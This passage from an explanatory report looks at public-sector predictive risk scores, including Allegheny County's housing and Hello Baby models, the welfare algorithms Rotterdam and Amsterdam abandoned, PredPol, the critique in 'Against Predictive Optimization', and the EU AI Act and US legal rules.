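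The fourth target also treats one night in a shelter the same as a year there. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County*, housing people who would soon have left a shelter anyway reduces homelessness less than housing those who face long-term instability. The county has now developed a model that predicts extended shelter stays. The number of days a person spends homeless would be a better target for the housing score than whether they become homeless.

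Applicants cannot opt out of the score, though staff can raise a case for discussion if the score seems wrong. About 5% have too little history in the county's records and answer a shorter questionnaire instead. The county built that questionnaire to predict the three original outcomes, so these applicants may be competing for the same homes under the old priorities.

### Using a similar prediction to offer help

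Hello Baby, which Allegheny County launched in 2020, offers support to parents of newborns. Its model estimates how likely a family is to become involved with the child welfare system (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020), so its target is close to that of the county's hotline tool. But a high score has very different consequences. A social worker and a family engagement specialist contact the family, and they assess its needs only if the parents consent (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020).

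The earlier threshold rule, p > C/(C + M), can justify offering help at a much lower risk than investigating, because a mistaken offer does less harm. Suppose an investigation prevents harm worth 100 when a family is in real trouble and does harm worth 25 when it is not. Investigating is then justified above a risk of 25/125, or 20%. An offer of help may prevent harm worth only 30, since many parents will decline it, but an unwanted offer might do harm worth as little as 1. Offering help is then justified above a risk of 1/31, or about 3%. A model with many false alarms could therefore be unfit for choosing whom to investigate but adequate for choosing whom to offer help.

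Missed families lose less too, because parents can ask for intensive support themselves or a clinician can refer them. A target that partly measures poverty also does less damage, because help with finding a childcare subsidy is useful to a poor family whether or not its child was ever in danger. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider move from predicting maltreatment toward lower-risk preventive systems, after critics objected to the harm caused by errors. It advises developers, before they build anything, to compare the accuracy a task needs with the accuracy they can realistically achieve.

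The remaining objections concern the scoring itself. Unless parents opt out, the model uses 59 facts about them, according to Pittsburgh Magazine's *A Helping Hand for New Parents in Allegheny County*. Hospital staff hand out an explanation, and the county mails a second notice. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the developers, told TalkPoverty (2019) that the process was "truly voluntary from start to finish". The visits are voluntary, but a parent who never reads the notices has not agreed to the scoring. Richard Wexler's organization, NCCPR, argues that the program does not meet the conditions that one of the county's own published ethics reviews set for an ethical opt-out. TalkPoverty adds that records of homelessness, jail and child welfare disproportionately cover poor people and people of color.

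The county has answered part of this. It excluded inputs that exist for only some families, such as Medicaid-funded services, according to its 2020 reply to the ethics reviews. Child Welfare Monitor reports that the county does not keep the scores, share them beyond program staff or use them in child protection. But Pennsylvania law requires social service staff who work with children to report suspected abuse, so any visitor parents accept may have to call the hotline about them. Asking parents for permission before running the model would meet most of the consent objection, but the program would miss parents who ignore the forms, and they may include some of the families most in need.

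### Why three cities stopped

Rotterdam shut down its welfare model in 2021 after the Court of Audit's report. According to Gemeente.nu, the model had inputs that could unintentionally select people by ethnicity, and the city had trained it only on recipients it had reinvestigated. Gemeente.nu suggests that data on all recipients would have been better, but recipients the city never checked have no label, so it needed a larger random sample.

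Amsterdam dropped Smart Check in November 2023, after its pilot failed to reduce investigations or remove the bias. The city had written down its aims beforehand, which made the failure hard to explain away.

In April 2020 the Los Angeles police chief, Michel Moore, ended the use of PredPol, citing budget pressure from the pandemic rather than any problem with the target. A year earlier, the department's inspector general could not tell from the available data whether the software reduced crime, and local activists had long campaigned against it. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 contested algorithms, of which organizations had abandoned 24, and suspect that the reasons given in public are often incomplete. The stated reason still matters, because a police force that stops only to save money has no recorded finding against the product and could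 buy a similar one when its budget recovers.

Some American states have also stopped using child welfare scores. Ho and Burke (2022) noted in *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* that Illinois had dropped a predictive tool. Oregon withdrew a tool similar to Allegheny's after criticism of the Allegheny tool.

It is hard to establish what Dutch cities use instead. Amsterdam returned to its caseworkers' screening, and Rotterdam said it was designing a more transparent replacement. Rotterdam's public register listed 20 algorithms, eight of them high-risk, when its auditors identified more than 60 that might carry risks. By then, about 90 Dutch municipalities had published entries in the national register, but most had not. Marjolein van Asselt, director of Rotterdam's Court of Audit, objected that civil servants were still making ethical choices that belonged to elected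 politicians. The same objection would apply if a city replaced a score with unpublished selection rules.

### Whether such scores are illegitimate in principle

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that the problem goes deeper than any one city's choices. By "predictive optimization" they mean using machine learning to predict a person's future and deciding about that person on the basis of the prediction. They identify seven recurring flaws:

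- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The target differs from what officials care about.
- The training data do not match the people scored.
- Events in people's lives are hard to predict.
- Technical fixes cannot remove unequal errors between groups.
- People cannot properly contest a decision, and a real appeals process would use up the promised savings.
- People change their behavior to suit the measure.

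Wang and colleagues examined eight prominent systems, including Allegheny's hotline tool, where they found concrete evidence of six of the seven flaws and partial evidence of the seventh. They argue that redesign can't remove the flaws without giving up what made the method attractive, and therefore call such systems "presumptively illegitimate". This puts the burden on developers to show that a tool avoids these flaws, instead of on critics to prove harm each time, but it does not ban such tools. In the journal version, Wang and colleagues (2024) say more mildly that the flaws cause the method "to fail on its own terms".

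Wang and colleagues' argument covers fewer city systems than it may seem to. PredPol falls outside their definition because it scored places rather than people. Smart Check arguably does too, since it imitated caseworkers' judgments instead of predicting a future event. Wang and colleagues don't consider a system legitimate just because it falls outside their definition, and several of the same flaws appear in such systems. They also set a higher bar for systems that impose burdens than for those that offer opportunities, which favors Hello Baby over the hotline tool.

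Defenders of these algorithms reply that the people who would otherwise decide have the same faults. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews research that began before the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book on the subject. The finding that statistical rules usually match or outperform experts is among the most consistent in social science. In one analysis of 136 comparisons, the rules were clearly more accurate in 46%, about equal in 48% and clearly worse in fewer than 6%.

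Recht also explains why the result is less surprising than it looks. In Meehl's comparisons, experts and statistical rules predict one of a few possible outcomes from the same recorded data, and are scored on their average success. If the future resembles the past, the best strategy is to follow past rates, as a statistical rule does. Meehl's example of what an expert might add is a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Someone who knows about the leg will predict that Friday correctly, but such cases may be too rare to change the average.

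This evidence supports using software to predict a given outcome, but it doesn't show whether that outcome was the right one to predict. For example, a model may forecast placements better than a hotline worker who isn't trying to forecast them.

The stronger argument in the reply is that human faults are harder to see. Amsterdam ran the same test on its caseworkers as on the model, and learned that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. But a city can look for such faults without buying software, by having reviewers recheck a sample of caseworkers' decisions.

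Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative does serious harm. The Colorado trial provides some of that justification for a score that caseworkers treat as advice. No welfare-fraud score has comparable evidence, so the presumption against using scores to impose penalties seems right. Wang and colleagues suggest allocating scarce benefits by a partial lottery among people who meet a minimum standard. Allegheny could hold one among housing applicants with similar scores, which would also let the county measure how much housing helps people at that level of risk.

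### Choosing whom to check without a score

A welfare office that stops scoring recipients has several ways to keep payments correct. The figures in this table use Rotterdam's 21% violation rate and the lower estimate of its model's gain.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks | Everyone has the same chance of a check, and the city learns the true violation rate | About 790 of every 1,000 checks find nothing |
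| Written rules by experts | The city can tell people exactly why it chose them | The experts' assumptions may discriminate |
| Risk score | About 105 more findings per 1,000 checks than random selection | It inherits faults in the labels and is hard to explain |
| Preventing errors | Fewer people build up a debt in the first place | It does little about deliberate fraud |

Prevention can be as useful as a risk score even if it works for very few people. At about 1,000 checks a year, Rotterdam would have gained those 105 extra findings annually. If clearer forms stopped one in 286 of its 30,000 recipients from making a mistake, the city would avoid the same number of violations. The two groups would not be identical, since the model may also find some fraudsters whom no form would deter. In Cursor, Hilde Weerts points out that a sound algorithm costs money to develop and maintain, and suggests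 that preventing fraud may be a better use of that money. She reports that Amnesty International wants the government to stop using such algorithms altogether. She partly agrees, but thinks a carefully built system could work in some cases.

A commission convened by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, took a middle position on Rotterdam and would allow profiling for welfare checks under strict conditions (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*). Its five members included Amsterdam's ombudsman and an alderman from Tilburg, and Rotterdam had not commissioned the work. The first consideration is the purpose of the check. It may be legitimate for a city to use poor literacy to find people who need help with a form, but using it to choose whom to investigate risks discriminating by origin.

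The commission judged 17 of the inputs Rotterdam had used and rejected 11, including neighborhood, sex, number of children, literacy and a caseworker's view of someone's assertiveness. It accepted six, including age, missed appointments and living arrangements. Even if age is acceptable in principle, accepting it is questionable in Rotterdam's case because the training data included so few young people.

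It also rejected models made of hundreds of decision trees, because a city could explain a selection only by stating how many trees had flagged the person. The city should be able to tell a recipient by letter that it chose people of a certain age with a certain living arrangement, so that the recipient can object. A simple statistical model or a written rule can meet that standard. The commission warned that written rules can also discriminate. One of Rotterdam's older themed checks, which targeted all young men on welfare in one neighborhood, shows how easily this can happen.

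The commission's main practical advice was to combine methods, change the profiles regularly and always keep some checks random. For instance, a city that does 1,000 checks a year could choose 400 at random and 600 by published rules. It could then use the random checks to see whether the rules found more violations than chance and whether they missed any group. The commission also wanted cities to treat mistakes first as a failure of their own procedures, offer alternatives to online forms, and perhaps pay recipients a small sum for cooperating. It pointed to French law, which gives people a right to make an administrative error in good faith.

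### The law in December 2026

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Act regulates some other predictions about individuals, and police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. A list that ranked people as likely shooters, as later versions of Chicago's list partly did, would be hard to defend under this ban. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen, and the Act doesn't apply to British police forces.

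Systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them, count as "high-risk". A model like Rotterdam's is probably one, because the investigations it prompted could lead the city to reduce or reclaim benefits. The duties for such systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since July 27, postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade federation, gives the new date for stand-alone systems as December 2, 2027. Until then, Dutch cities must rely mainly on data protection, equal treatment and administrative law.

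One of the postponed duties will require developers to state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure, which should force them to explain how the proxy target relates to the intended outcome. Public bodies will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a system. Neither duty requires proof that the target is a good one. The July amendment also widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That may help cities such as Amsterdam that have had to use nationality as a rough substitute for ethnic origin.

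On February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a national system that combined government records to flag people for possible benefit, tax and labor fraud. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found that the law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights because the system was too opaque for anyone to check. The ruling did not forbid risk models in general, and Rotterdam kept using its own until 2021.

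The United States has no comparable national law for the scores that cities and counties use. People can challenge individual systems in court. Medicaid recipients in Arkansas did so after an algorithm cut their hours of home care, and a state court invalidated the system. New York City requires its agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. Santa Cruz, California, an early PredPol customer, banned predictive policing in 2020 unless the city council finds that a system protects civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the system, roughly as Wang and colleagues want.

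The US Department of Housing and Urban Development requires communities that receive its homelessness funding to assess applicants and set an order of priority for long-term housing. If Allegheny abandoned its housing score, it would still need another way to set that order.
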